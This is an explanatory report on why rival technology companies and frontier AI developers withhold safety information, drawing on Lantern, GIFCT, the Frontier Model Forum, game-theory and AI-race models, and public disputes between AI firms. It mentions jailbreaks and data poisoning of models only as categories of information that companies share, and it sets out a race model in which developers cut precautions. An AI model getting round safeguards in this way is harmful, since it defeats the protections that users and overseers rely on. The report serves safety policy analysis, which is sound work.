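# How competition between technology companies obstructs voluntary cooperation on online safety and AI risk, and what regulators can do about it

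## What rival companies can share about safety

Technology companies that compete for the same users can still help one another prevent harm. Social media platforms, games, file storage services and payment services often face the same abusers. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, often face the same attacks. Safety information is anything one of these companies learns that would help another prevent harm, such as details of an account, a fault in a model or a way to test for danger. A company can share this information with its rivals or keep it.

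The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* describes a case involving a 17-year-old in Brazil. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, found signs that he had coerced at least two girls into producing sexual abuse material and had pressed victims to harm themselves during livestreams on another platform. Meta reported the case to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for such reports, and gave other companies the links and account names it had found from the chat service Discord. The games platform Roblox used this information to trace alternate accounts linked to a user already banned for child exploitation content. Discord also found accounts to ban.

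The earlier ban had not removed those alternate accounts. The Tech Coalition, an association of technology companies that works against child sexual abuse online, does not say whether Meta knew about that ban, but even services owned by the same company do not always share information about bans. In 2022 Meta told Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, that when its WhatsApp service banned a user, it did not share the information with Facebook or Instagram, so someone banned from WhatsApp could still open an Instagram account. WhatsApp was then banning 300,000 accounts a month for child sexual exploitation and abuse material, according to eSafety's *World-first report shows leading tech companies are not doing enough*.

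Abusers also spread their activity over several services before any of them imposes a ban. In the usual pattern, according to Sean Litton's *Announcing Lantern*, an adult approaches a child in a public forum, often posing as a peer, then steers the conversation to a private chat or a different platform, so any one company may see only a fragment. A man who pleaded guilty in the United States in September 2025 had used Instagram, Snapchat, Discord, Yubo and other apps between late 2019 and May 2023. Investigators had identified 84 victims by December 2025, according to the US Department of Justice (2025). People who misuse AI models try several services too. Gülen (2025) reported in *This is the kind of request that gets you banned by OpenAI* that OpenAI removed accounts that had used ChatGPT for phishing and malware and had also explored the Chinese service DeepSeek.

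Three bodies were set up to help rival companies share safety information. Technology companies founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017 to keep terrorists and violent extremists from exploiting their platforms. Lantern, which the Tech Coalition launched in 2023, lets companies alert one another to suspected child sexual abuse. The Frontier Model Forum, also launched in 2023, does similar work on the most serious AI risks for Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

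### Kinds of safety information

| Kind | Example | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes (short digital fingerprints of files) | The fingerprint of a known abuse image or terrorist video | Any service that stores or carries files |
| Signals (clues that are not themselves illegal content) | An account name, a link, a code word, a pattern of approaches to children | Services where the same person may be active, including payment firms |
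| Model weaknesses | A jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards | Developers whose models may fail in the same way |
| Incident findings | An account of how a group used a chatbot to write malware | Other AI developers, platforms where the results appear, regulators |
| Test results | Evidence that a model could help someone build a biological weapon | Developers of models with similar abilities, governments |
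| Safety techniques | Software that recognises known images, a set of test questions | Any company, above all a small one with few safety staff |

Lantern's signals include both hashes and account names, which the receiving company has to handle differently. A hash lets software recognise another copy of a file that somebody has already examined, but it can't help detect a new image or a conversation. An account name or a demand for payment can point to abuse that no known file would reveal, though Litton stresses that such clues are not proof, and the receiving company has to investigate. Lantern's members shared 369,230 hashes in 2025 and only 6,941 pieces of account information, but the number of signals is a poor measure of their value. Signals from Meta led the payments company Block to 18 Cash App accounts connected to suspected sales or purchases of abuse material, and the Tech Coalition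 says those payments would otherwise have been difficult to link to such material.

For AI developers, the nearest equivalent is a weakness in a model. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement that covers jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model fail, and data poisoning (tampering with the material a model learns from). According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it had already helped notify researchers at other member companies about jailbreaks that Anthropic had published. Attackers can use such details as readily as defenders can, so much of this material has to be shared privately.

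Incident findings are often most useful to a company in a different line of business. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) reproduces posts on X whose text and images were generated with ChatGPT by a group that apparently supported the Chinese government's priorities. OpenAI can close the ChatGPT accounts, but only X can take down the posts. Sharing findings about accounts whose users tried both ChatGPT and DeepSeek is harder, because DeepSeek does not belong to the Forum and learns of OpenAI's findings only if OpenAI publishes them or contacts it directly. Some findings also lose their value quickly. After the attacks in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, GIFCT members set up a protocol for alerting one another to ongoing violence that might lead to violent footage spreading across their platforms (GIFCT, 2022).

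Test results are more awkward to share with a competitor because they can reveal something about what an unreleased model can do. The Forum's agreement also covers "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, to mount cyberattacks or to act autonomously. Sharing these results would give a rival that expects to reach the same ability soon time to prepare safeguards.

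Safety techniques reveal less about a company's products and can spread widely, but companies that have them don't always use them. Microsoft developed PhotoDNA, software that recognises known child abuse images, and companies around the world now rely on it. eSafety puts PhotoDNA's rate of false matches at one in 50 billion. In 2022, however, Apple and Microsoft confirmed that they made no attempt to detect abuse material stored in iCloud and OneDrive, which meant Microsoft was not using its own tool on material stored in its own service.

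### Three levels of cooperation

Rival companies can share safety information, agree on common standards or tests, or agree to limit their own activities. Each option leaves a company with fewer decisions to make on its own than the one before.

Sharing information is the least demanding form of cooperation. During Lantern's pilot phase, the file-storage service MEGA shared links with Meta, which used them to investigate its own platforms and removed more than 10,000 Facebook profiles, Facebook pages and Instagram accounts, Litton reported. Among AI developers, members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, according to its *Progress Update*. The sender spends staff time, and a rival may learn who got past its defences or how its model fails. But the sender doesn't have to change its product, and the recipient doesn't have to act. Lantern's members check each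 signal against their own policies before acting, and the programme has no automatic enforcement.

Companies can share standards for their internal procedures. In child safety, many online services now use the same system to classify abuse images when they report to NCMEC, and the Tech Coalition planned to align Lantern's categories with it in 2026. AI companies can similarly share tests. Forum members have used the information they exchanged to develop evaluation datasets, and guidance on model outputs, for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve either a legitimate user or an attacker.

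Adopting a common test demands more of a company than receiving a jailbreak from a rival, which it can ignore. The company has to run the test, may have to rebuild its own methods around it, and must accept a result that outsiders could compare with a competitor's. It also loses the freedom to choose the measure on which it looks best. Such comparisons can be uncomfortable. Before eSafety's 2022 inquiry, each company could describe its response to users' reports of child sexual exploitation as fast without much fear of contradiction. The regulator then put detailed questions to several companies at once, and their average response times ranged from four minutes at Snap to two days at Microsoft.

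Agreeing to hold back products goes further still, because it affects what a company sells and when. In AI this is called coordinated delay, an agreement between companies to postpone or limit the training or release of models. In a hypothetical example, developers might agree that none of them will release a model able to give serious help with a biological weapon until all have safeguards that pass a common test. In 2022 Apple and Microsoft had no technology to detect live-streamed child abuse in video chats on FaceTime, Skype or Teams. Under a hypothetical online-safety agreement, rival services could withhold video calls between adults and unknown children until they had such technology. As the Forum describes it, its own agreement governs the exchange and use of information and places no limit on training or release.

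The current work closest to coordinated delay concerns "red lines", thresholds of risk that no AI system should cross. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) treats red lines and incident monitoring together, arguing that incident data provide the evidence needed to set and enforce the thresholds. The levels of cooperation therefore depend on one another. Developers can hardly agree to stop at a certain capability if they measure it differently, and they will struggle to design the measurement if each knows only about its own failures. But a shared threshold leads to coordinated delay only if companies promise to stop when they reach it.

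A company gives up more by promising to delay a model than by sharing a hash. It loses revenue from the first day, and perhaps its lead, while the safety benefit depends on its rivals delaying too. If one of them secretly continues training, the company that kept its word falls behind and the danger remains. The company must also keep resisting new temptations to break its promise, whereas sharing a file is finished once the other side has it. And an agreement between competitors to withhold products comes much closer to what competition law forbids than an exchange of jailbreaks does.

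### What "voluntary" means

Cooperation is voluntary when no law requires a company to join, share what it knows or act on what it receives. According to the Tech Coalition's *Advancing child safety through signal sharing*, Lantern's participants decide which signals to send and which to take in. Only companies that join take on Lantern's obligations. Each signs a legal agreement with the other participants, completes yearly training and a yearly review, and follows rules on what it may share and how long it may keep information.

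An investigation often involves both voluntary and compulsory steps. Snap, the maker of Snapchat, points out that US law does not require companies to look for sexual exploitation on their services. A company that finds illegal abuse material must by law report it to NCMEC, but alerting another platform where the abuser has an account is voluntary. Such an alert brought Roblox and Discord into the Brazilian case.

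The same distinction applies in AI safety. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* separates continuous, multidirectional information sharing from incident reporting, in which a defined event triggers a formal notice to an authority, usually because a law or order requires it. A near miss below the legal threshold may still be worth knowing about, and the Forum argues that voluntary channels suit it better. In this view, if the law defines incidents too broadly, officials receive so many reports that they miss the serious ones, and companies become warier of telling one another anything that might trigger a duty to report. The Forum represents the companies that such duties would bind, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the drafting problem is real, because legislators have to define an "incident" before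 anyone knows what most AI incidents will look like.

That shortage of knowledge is one reason governments have often left safety cooperation to the industry. The companies hold the data and employ most of the people who can interpret it, and rules written in a hurry can work badly. *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* (Vykhrest, 2025), written by a former member of TikTok's safety staff, cites Germany's NetzDG, a law on illegal online speech, as an example of policymaking driven by crisis that produced too blunt a law. Another reason is that abusers exploit gaps between jurisdictions, and a private agreement can cover a company's services in many countries at once, while a national law may not.

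Leaving safety measures to companies has caused delays. Vykhrest also notes that platforms had no formal way to share information about threats until they created GIFCT, after years of material from the Islamic State group. Australia's regulator had asked companies how they dealt with child abuse material but failed to get clear answers. Once the Online Safety Act 2021 allowed it to compel them, it gave seven services 28 days to reply, with fines of up to A$550,000 a day for not doing so, and all seven answered. The United Kingdom has since moved towards firmer expectations. Ofcom's *Statement* on additional safety measures recommends that certain services ban users who share child sexual abuse content, and it widens the range of services that should check files against known hashes. However, banning a user from one service does not by itself alert others.

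## Working out why a company would withhold safety information

A company that keeps safety information from its rivals may be protecting a commercial lead. It may also distrust the recipient, fear a lawsuit or lack the staff to prepare the material. Each reason needs a different remedy. For example, a secure database does little if the company is unwilling to use it on any terms, and a fine does little if the company is short of staff.

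A regulator can find the reason by considering one piece of information and one other company that could receive it, then estimating how the first company would fare if both shared, if it shared alone, if only the other shared, and if neither did. Asking whether a company supports cooperation in general reveals little, because the same company may share hashes of abuse images but closely guard its training methods.

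It is more useful to ask the company's managers whether they would send their own findings if the rival's had already arrived. If they would still refuse, assurances about the rival won't help, and somebody has to make sharing less harmful to the company or more beneficial. If they would share once they felt sure the rival would too, the problem is trust. If they would share whatever the rival did, but haven't, the obstacle is probably practical, such as an incompatible file format or having nobody to send the material to. Managers don't always answer frankly, so it helps to compare their answers with what the company does.

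### A game with two companies

Suppose two AI developers each know of a weakness that affects the other's model. A developer that shares what it knows loses 2, in staff time and competitive advantage, and the recipient gains protection worth 3. If both share, each gains 3 and loses 2, for a net gain of 1. The numbers are invented, but real cases can have the same structure.

| What happens | Payoffs to A and B | Payoffs with a bonus of 4 each when both share |
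|---|---|---|
| Both share | 1, 1 | 5, 5 |
| Only A shares | −2, 3 | −2, 3 |
| Only B shares | 3, −2 | 3, −2 |
| Neither shares | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without the bonus, each company does better by withholding, whatever the other does. If B shares, A gets 3 by withholding and only 1 by sharing. If B withholds, A gets 0 by withholding and loses 2 by sharing. The same is true for B, so both withhold and get 0, although each would have got 1 if both had shared. Each would like to free-ride, that is, to benefit from what the other shares while sharing nothing.

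The bonus represents a benefit that appears only when both companies share. For example, two platforms may each hold half the evidence about an abuser and recognise him only when they combine it. If its rival shares, a company now does better by sharing too, because it gets 5 instead of 3, but if its rival withholds, it still does better by withholding. Each company's choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do, which makes this an assurance game.

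Let p be A's estimate of the chance that B will share. Sharing then brings A an average of 5p − 2(1 − p), or 7p − 2, and withholding brings an average of 3p. The two are equal when p is one half, so A shares only if it puts the chance at 50% or more. If each company puts the other's chance of sharing at 40%, both withhold and get nothing, even though both would gain from sharing. A public quarrel between their leaders could push the estimates that low. In the game without the bonus, a quarrel would change nothing, because each company would do better by withholding even if it were certain the other would share.

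Reducing the cost of sharing also helps in the assurance game. If the cost falls from 2 to 1, a company needs to be 25% confident that its rival will share, down from 50%. In the game without the bonus, the same reduction would not be enough, because a company whose rival shares would get 2 by sharing and 3 by withholding.

Companies can sustain cooperation if they deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose each company shares for as long as the other does and stops for good after one refusal. A company that keeps sharing earns 1 in every period, while one that withholds earns 3 once and nothing afterwards. If a company values a gain in the next period at d times the same gain now, steady sharing is worth 1 + d + d² + …, or 1/(1 − d). Sharing is therefore worth at least as much as withholding only if d is two-thirds or more.

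If each period is a week, most companies are patient enough to keep sharing. But d is also lower when the relationship might end. A company that values next year's gains at 90% of this year's, and sees a 30% chance that the arrangement will collapse before then, has a d of 0.63 and withholds. Sharing is even harder to sustain when refusals are difficult to spot. If a company can withhold for two periods before its partner notices, it collects 3 twice, and d has to reach about 0.82 for it to share. Repetition therefore encourages sharing most in small, frequent exchanges, such as weekly lists of hashes, and least when a discovery could decide who leads the market.

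### Races to build AI

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) used a game of this kind to study how much AI companies invest in safety. All three researchers worked at OpenAI at the time. The paper did not model information sharing, but its condition for cooperation also applies to it. A company cooperates if it expects to do better by cooperating, given how likely it thinks others are to cooperate.

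In their account, five conditions make cooperation more likely: confidence that others will cooperate, large gains when everyone does, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, a small gain for a company that exploits another's cooperation, and a heavy loss when nobody cooperates. A regulator can ask which of these a proposed remedy would change. For instance, anonymous reporting reduces the loss from sharing alone, and a penalty for withholding reduces the gain from exploiting others.

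A single circumstance often changes several of these factors at once. When two developers are nearly level, each has more to gain by exploiting the other's restraint, and each knows this about the other, so trust also falls. Askell and colleagues add that very fast progress would make development more like a game played once, which removes much of the benefit of repeated dealing. They also see value in some forgiveness, because without it a single misunderstanding could end cooperation permanently.

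Their pessimistic scenarios assume at least a moderate advantage to being first, which they accept may be wrong because a company that enters later can learn from the pioneer's research and mistakes. They also assume that companies either cooperate or don't, and that each knows exactly what the other is doing. In practice, a company may underinvest in safety unintentionally because it underestimated a risk. To study a bad case, they treat companies as caring only about profit, but they call this assumption implausible and warn that it can become self-fulfilling. A regulator who assumes the worst of every safety team may alienate the employees who want to share safety information.

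*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the danger of a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 for no precautions and 1 for complete safety. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams.

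If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), where n is the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and both μ and e set to 1, the safety level is one half and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance rises to 80%. In the two-team case, halving the enmity, e, raises the safety level to 1 and removes the risk, because a team that minds less about losing has less reason to cut safety.

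In this model, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if both teams can see each other's capabilities. A team with a comfortable lead can take precautions, but one that sees a competitor close behind drops them to stay ahead. This gives a developer a defensible reason to hesitate before sharing test results, which can reveal how far its next AI system has advanced.

The argument does not extend to safety information in general. In the model, every precaution slows a team down, and teams cannot share findings that would make each other's AI safer. The model therefore gives no reason to withhold information about a jailbreak or a way to prevent one. It does suggest that shared test results should leave out details that reveal a company's progress without helping others prepare. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy can hinder the trust companies need to agree to slow down.

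### Sharing information about cyberattacks

Economists have studied a closely related problem in computer security, where the US government has long encouraged companies to tell one another about attacks. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that each spend money to reduce the chance of a breach. When one firm shares what it knows, part of its spending also protects the other.

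One of their formulas puts the chance of a breach at 1/((x + 1)(y + 1)), where x is the firm's own spending and y is the part of the other firm's spending that benefits it through sharing. Suppose a breach costs 100. A firm on its own does best to spend 9, which leaves a 10% chance of a breach and a total expected cost of 19. If both firms must share three-quarters of what they know, each spends 4 and benefits from 3 of the other's spending, which cuts its chance of a breach to 5% and its total expected cost to 9.

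Sharing information does not always improve security. Gordon and colleagues found that, under a different formula, a firm that receives information cuts its own security spending so much that a breach becomes slightly more likely, though its total costs still fall.

When each firm can choose how much to share, however, the only stable outcome in this model is that neither shares anything. Sharing has no direct cost, but a firm that receives more help spends less on its own security and so has less to offer in return, which leaves the firm that shared worse off.

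This result already assumes that a firm gains nothing when its rival suffers a breach, which makes sharing more likely. Gordon and colleagues note that if customers left the damaged firm for its competitor, that alone would give the competitor some reason to withhold information. The same would hold for an AI developer whose rival had to withdraw a faulty model.

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reach a more hopeful conclusion by including customers and prices. In their model, two firms decide how much to invest in security and how much information to share, then set their prices. When one firm shares, customers gain confidence in the other firm, which can then raise its price. This lets the sharer raise its own price too. The effect is greatest when the products are close substitutes, because price competition is fiercest between them.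 Gal-Or and Ghose therefore expect more sharing in more competitive industries, and more from larger firms. They also find that sharing by one firm encourages the other to share.

Part of this benefit comes from higher prices, which a competition authority would be unlikely to welcome. The conclusion also depends on sharing raising customers' demand for the recipient's product. If it lowered demand, neither firm would share anything. And the model assumes that a firm gains more from the first small amount of sharing than it loses through leaks, which builds in some cooperation from the start.

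Gal-Or and Ghose cite an alleged leak. In January 2003, Next Generation Software Services accused CERT, a US government-sponsored centre for reporting security problems, of passing on weaknesses that the company had reported to it. The company believed the information had reached potential competitors, and it cut its ties with the centre.

Whether the gloomy or the hopeful model fits a case depends largely on whether customers notice the sharing. Parents may think better of a games platform that belongs to a well-known child-safety scheme. But an AI developer's customers rarely learn that it warned a rival about a jailbreak, because such warnings are usually private. The developer then has to benefit in other ways, mainly from the warnings it receives in return.

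### Predictions for each kind of safety information

The table applies the method to a company deciding whether to share with a direct competitor. A lead here means an advantage in product quality or timing.

| Kind of information | What the sharer may lose | What it may gain | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes of known abuse material | Some staff time; no lead | Hashes from others, fewer copies in circulation, a better reputation | Easy |
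| Signals such as account names | Privacy complaints, or legal claims from people wrongly suspected | Clues from others about the same abusers | Workable if companies trust one another to check and protect the data |
| Model weaknesses | Reputation, and more attacks if details leak | Early warning of weaknesses that others find | Workable in private, and easier once the sharer has fixed the fault |
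| Findings about outside attackers | Some staff time; details of how it detects abuse | Help in stopping the group, credit for catching it | Fairly easy |
| Findings about its own failures | Reputation, and evidence for lawsuits or regulators | Similar accounts from others | Hard |
| Test results on unreleased models | A lead, and unwelcome attention from regulators | Shared warning of dangerous abilities | Hard before release, easier afterwards |
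| Safety tools that do not improve the product | Little beyond development costs | Reputation, wider protection | Easy |
| Safety techniques that improve the product | A lead | Some credit from researchers and possible recruits | Hard; the company delays or withholds |

Platforms have little commercial reason to withhold abuse hashes, because keeping them exclusive wins no customers. Lantern's members share far more hashes than account details, but this is only weak evidence for that explanation, because software can produce hashes in bulk while an investigator has to look into each account.

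Companies can share some safety techniques without helping their rivals compete, but not others. Microsoft could let other companies use PhotoDNA without making a rival's email or file storage more attractive. A method that makes an AI model follow instructions more reliably may prevent harm, but it also makes the model more useful, so a developer that shares the method helps its rivals sell a better product.

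Whether a company withholds safety information can depend on who would receive it. A social media platform risks little by warning a payments company about a suspected seller of abuse material, because the two don't compete for the same users. But it may hesitate to tell a direct rival how many such sellers it found.

### Evidence of companies withholding

The closest study of why companies withhold safety information is *My Precious Crash Data* (Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), which looks at self-driving cars. The researchers interviewed twelve people at twelve organisations in 2023 about records of crashes and near-crashes. Half worked in the traditional car industry and half in specialised autonomous driving. The interviews lasted 50 to 90 minutes, and two of the researchers sorted the answers into themes.

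All the interviewees saw benefits in sharing data. One described test cars in the San Francisco Bay Area repeatedly collecting the same data on the same streets, which made no economic sense to him. Yet none reported using outside safety-critical data to design vehicles. Most did not want to share their own data because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

They explained that crash data can show a rival which situations a company treats as dangerous, how it builds its machine-learning systems, where its vehicles fail and who might be liable. One engineering manager described examining the images on which a model had failed, adding similar images to the training set and testing again until the fault disappeared. A rival with a collection of such failures could use it to improve its own cars in the same way. In *Why companies don't share AV crash data and how they could*,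 an article about the research, Kelley also puts possession of crash data at the core of competition in the industry.

This matches the prediction for techniques that improve the product. It also resembles the game without the bonus, in which each company withholds even though all would benefit if all shared. But the published findings don't show whether these companies would share if their rivals went first, so an assurance game remains possible. The sample is also limited, because Sandhaus and colleagues recruited through their own professional networks and most interviewees were engineers and researchers, who can describe a company's attitudes better than its board's decisions. The year was also turbulent for the industry, with layoffs at Waymo and a shrinking fleet at Cruise.

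Companies can also report what the law requires but withhold the information needed to interpret it. The United States has required reports of crashes involving automated driving systems since 2021, but according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), the national database does not link them to miles driven. Researchers therefore cannot use the database alone to calculate how often these vehicles crash per mile.

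Evidence on online safety supports the same conclusion but is narrower in scope. *Data landscape review report 2024 to 2025* (2026), commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, drew on 13 interviews, 9 survey replies and more than 55 earlier reports. It describes many large platforms as reluctant to share data because they regard it as a key competitive asset. For example, they often know how common a particular harm is on their services but don't want to disclose it. According to the report, they share data when doing so suits their financial or regulatory interests.

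Most of this testimony comes from people outside the platforms, mainly from firms that sell safety technology and want the data to build their products. These firms have an interest in portraying the platforms as uncooperative. Sharing data with a rival is also riskier than sharing it with a supplier, because the rival could use it to win customers, but a rival could offer information in return. The review is therefore better evidence that platforms see commercial value in their data than of how they treat one another.

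There is less public evidence about frontier AI developers. Outsiders can count only the safety papers that a developer publishes, so they cannot tell whether a drop in publications means that the company has become more secretive, moved its researchers to other work or found less. The Frontier Model Forum's description of what its information-sharing agreement covers does not mention methods for training a safer model, the category of information that companies have the strongest commercial reason to withhold. The omission suggests that members may hold these methods back, but it does not prove it, because they remain free to publish them.

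A regulator with access to a developer could get much closer to knowing why it withheld safety information. It could ask for a list of the safety findings that staff completed in the past year, with the date of each, whether the company published it or told anyone privately, and who decided. If the company released findings about attackers within weeks but held back techniques that improve its products until after the next model launch, that would strongly suggest a commercial motive.

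### Checking other explanations

Companies usually give other reasons for withholding information, and some of those reasons are sound. Each reason implies something an outsider can check.

If cost is the real obstacle, a company should start taking part once someone else bears it. DSIT's review describes a case like this. Small platforms such as Blipfoto, a photo-journal website, struggled with the price and security requirements of a list of abuse-image hashes kept by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. The charity and a technology firm, Cyacomb, gave Blipfoto a tool that checks images against the list without the website having to hold it, and Blipfoto joined.

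The cost of sharing explains less about why large companies withhold safety information. The interviewees in the self-driving study thought that their employers' existing methods for reducing and summarising data would also work for sharing, at little extra cost. Collecting and labelling the data is expensive, though, and this adds to the commercial motive for withholding it, because a company that has paid for a dataset does not want to give it to a competitor that has not.

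Privacy law is a weak explanation when the company could remove the personal details and leave the useful part. Most of the interviewees already blurred faces in road footage to protect people's identities, and Sandhaus and colleagues concluded that privacy might be only an "excuse". Privacy law is a better explanation in cases of online abuse, where an account name is useful because it identifies someone. One person interviewed for the UK review described legal reviews, data protection assessments and several access agreements before any data could cross a border. Still, Lantern's members exchange account names under agreed rules, so the law does not prevent all such sharing. A company that blames competition law should be able to say which exchange it believes the law forbids.

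The risk of helping attackers is a good reason not to publish a working jailbreak, but a weaker reason not to warn the affected developers in confidence. Private channels also carry some risk. Gal-Or and Ghose mention a hacker who intercepted CERT documents about a flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details to a public mailing list. Still, if a company told neither its rivals nor a government body, that risk alone does not explain why it withheld the information.

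If a company says it lacks the time to share safety information, its flattering and embarrassing findings should be equally delayed. Suppose a developer publishes its best safety scores on the day it launches a model but takes a year to publish an account of a failed safeguard. It evidently has people who can write up results, and has chosen which results they write up. A regulator can test the company's explanation further by offering to accept a one-page form or a telephone call instead of a full report.

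A company may have several reasons for withholding safety information. It makes sense to address practical obstacles early, partly because they are often cheap to fix. If the company still withholds the information after someone has paid the costs, removed the personal data and provided a secure channel, a commercial motive becomes much more likely.

### Whether competition makes companies safer

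Some economists would object that competition does more for safety than this account allows, for reasons that Askell and colleagues set out. Customers who know how safe a product is will pay less for a dangerous one or refuse to buy it. Accidents damage a company's reputation and expose it to lawsuits and stricter regulation. Employees care about the effects of what they build, and staff at technology companies have told their employers so. A company that expects to deal with customers, regulators and employees for years has good reason to invest in safety.

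Self-driving cars offer some evidence that companies can compete on safety. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reported by Axios, found that Waymo's vehicles had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. A company with such a record can use it to attract passengers, which gives its competitors a reason to catch up.

The argument depends on customers being able to judge safety, and Askell and colleagues doubt that they can with advanced AI. Few buyers can inspect a complex model, and even its developer may not know how it will fail. Waiting for accidents to show how safe a model is would be a poor method if one of them could be catastrophic. Much of the harm may also fall on people who never bought the product. For example, an abuser banned from one platform may approach a child on another, and that child may never have used the first platform.

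Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet they have not abandoned safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, legal liability and market pressure together make dangerous products expensive to sell. If so, competition works best where rules already punish unsafe products. In 2019, Askell and colleagues found few such rules aimed at AI.

Even when customers reward safety, companies may withhold safety information, because the more customers prefer the safest product, the more a company gains by being the only one that knows how to make it. Sandhaus and colleagues found that fierce competition over safety in the car industry strengthened companies' wish to keep data in-house. Competition can therefore lead companies to spend more on safety while still repeating mistakes their rivals have already made.

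When customers blame the whole industry for one company's accident, a developer has a selfish reason to help prevent accidents at rival companies, because its own sales would suffer too. Past incidents can show whether this is the case. Competitors that gained customers after a company's last serious failure have a reason to keep their safety knowledge to themselves, but those that also lost customers, or faced new restrictions because of the failure, have something to gain by sharing.

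## How public disputes between companies and their leaders affect cooperation

Technology leaders have called their rivals dishonest, sued them and objected to sharing a board with them. When the same companies fail to cooperate on safety, the quarrel is not necessarily the cause, because companies that quarrel usually compete as well, and competition alone can make them withhold information. A mediator or clearer rules may restore cooperation if the quarrel is the cause, but reconciling two chief executives will change little if their companies are withholding information because they compete.

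To judge whether a quarrel or ordinary competition is keeping two companies from cooperating, an official can first look at what changed when the quarrel began. Competition between two companies rarely changes overnight, so if they exchanged jailbreaks every month and stopped when their leaders fell out, the quarrel is the likelier cause. If they never exchanged any, the quarrel explains little. The official can also look at what kind of information is being withheld. A company gains almost nothing commercially by withholding hashes of abuse images, so if it stops sending them after an argument, it is probably reacting to the argument. If it keeps sending hashes but withholds test results on its next model, it may have withheld those results even without the argument.

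A public dispute can obstruct cooperation in four ways. It can make a company doubt that its rival will reciprocate, or fear that the rival will use shared material against it in court or in publicity. It can lead companies to keep a rival out of a joint body, or to refuse to join one that includes the rival. It can also make people see every safety proposal as a commercial move.

### Doubts about whether a rival will reciprocate

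In the assurance game described earlier, a company shares only if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to share. A dispute that lowers its estimate from 60% to 40% ends sharing, but one that lowers it from 95% to 75% does not. Disputes should therefore do the most damage to new arrangements, in which companies have little experience of each other, and the least to those with a long record of exchanges.

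A public dispute can also make companies doubt that an arrangement will last. In the earlier example of repeated dealing, a company withheld information because it saw a 30% chance that the arrangement would collapse within a year. It would have kept sharing if it had put the chance at 20%, and a public dispute could easily raise its estimate from 20% to 30%.

OpenAI and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, gave each other several reasons for distrust in early 2026. In February, shortly after OpenAI announced plans to test advertisements in ChatGPT, Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements that mocked advertising in chatbots. Anthropic said its own chatbot, Claude, would stay ad-free. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the campaign "clearly dishonest" and said OpenAI would never run advertisements the way Anthropic had depicted them.

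In March the companies clashed over military contracts. Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on how the US Defense Department could use Claude, and OpenAI had then reached its own agreement with the department. Altman said the agreement contained similar protections against domestic mass surveillance and against weapons that fire without human responsibility. In a leaked memo to staff, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's account "straight up lies" and the protections "safety theater". He later apologised for the memo's tone.

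The two disputes should not affect trust equally. A company can think a rival's advertisement is unfair and still expect the rival to warn it about a jailbreak. An accusation that the rival's safety promises are only for show directly concerns whether the rival would keep its side of an exchange.

Even so, the quarrels did not keep the companies from finding common ground. By July, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, broadly agreed on the outline of a framework for AI. By mid-September, their companies had been discussing safety for several weeks. The quarrels may still have delayed these talks or prevented smaller exchanges that outsiders never hear about.

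### Fear of lawsuits and bad publicity

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, invested $38 million in its early years, and later started a competing company, xAI. In his lawsuit, he accused OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Altman's top deputy of turning OpenAI into a moneymaking business behind his back, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers argued that the suit was a tactic to slow a competitor, which Musk denied, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*.

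On 18 May 2026, a nine-person jury in Oakland, California, deliberated for about two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day and dismissed his claims. She said she had been ready to "dismiss on the spot", Fortune (2026) reported. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had wronged Musk. He maintained that Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman had enriched themselves by "stealing a charity", and announced an appeal, according to the Free Press Journal.

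A lawsuit between companies can discourage them from sharing safety information because each side in a US civil case can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. If a safety team writes a frank account of a failed safeguard for a rival's safety team, the rival's lawyers might later quote it as evidence of negligence. Lawsuits over cooperation itself add to this worry. X, Musk's social media company, has sued advertisers over their joint work on brand safety, and another suit alleges that AI companies agreed to slow down.

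Withholding an account of a failure from a rival gives a company only limited protection, because the other side in a lawsuit may obtain it from the company's own files if it is relevant to the case. Sharing the account mainly adds the risk that the rival learns of a failure it would not otherwise have known to ask about. The company can reduce this risk by sending only what the recipient needs to protect its own product, such as the form of an attack and a way to block it, and leaving out who missed the fault and when.

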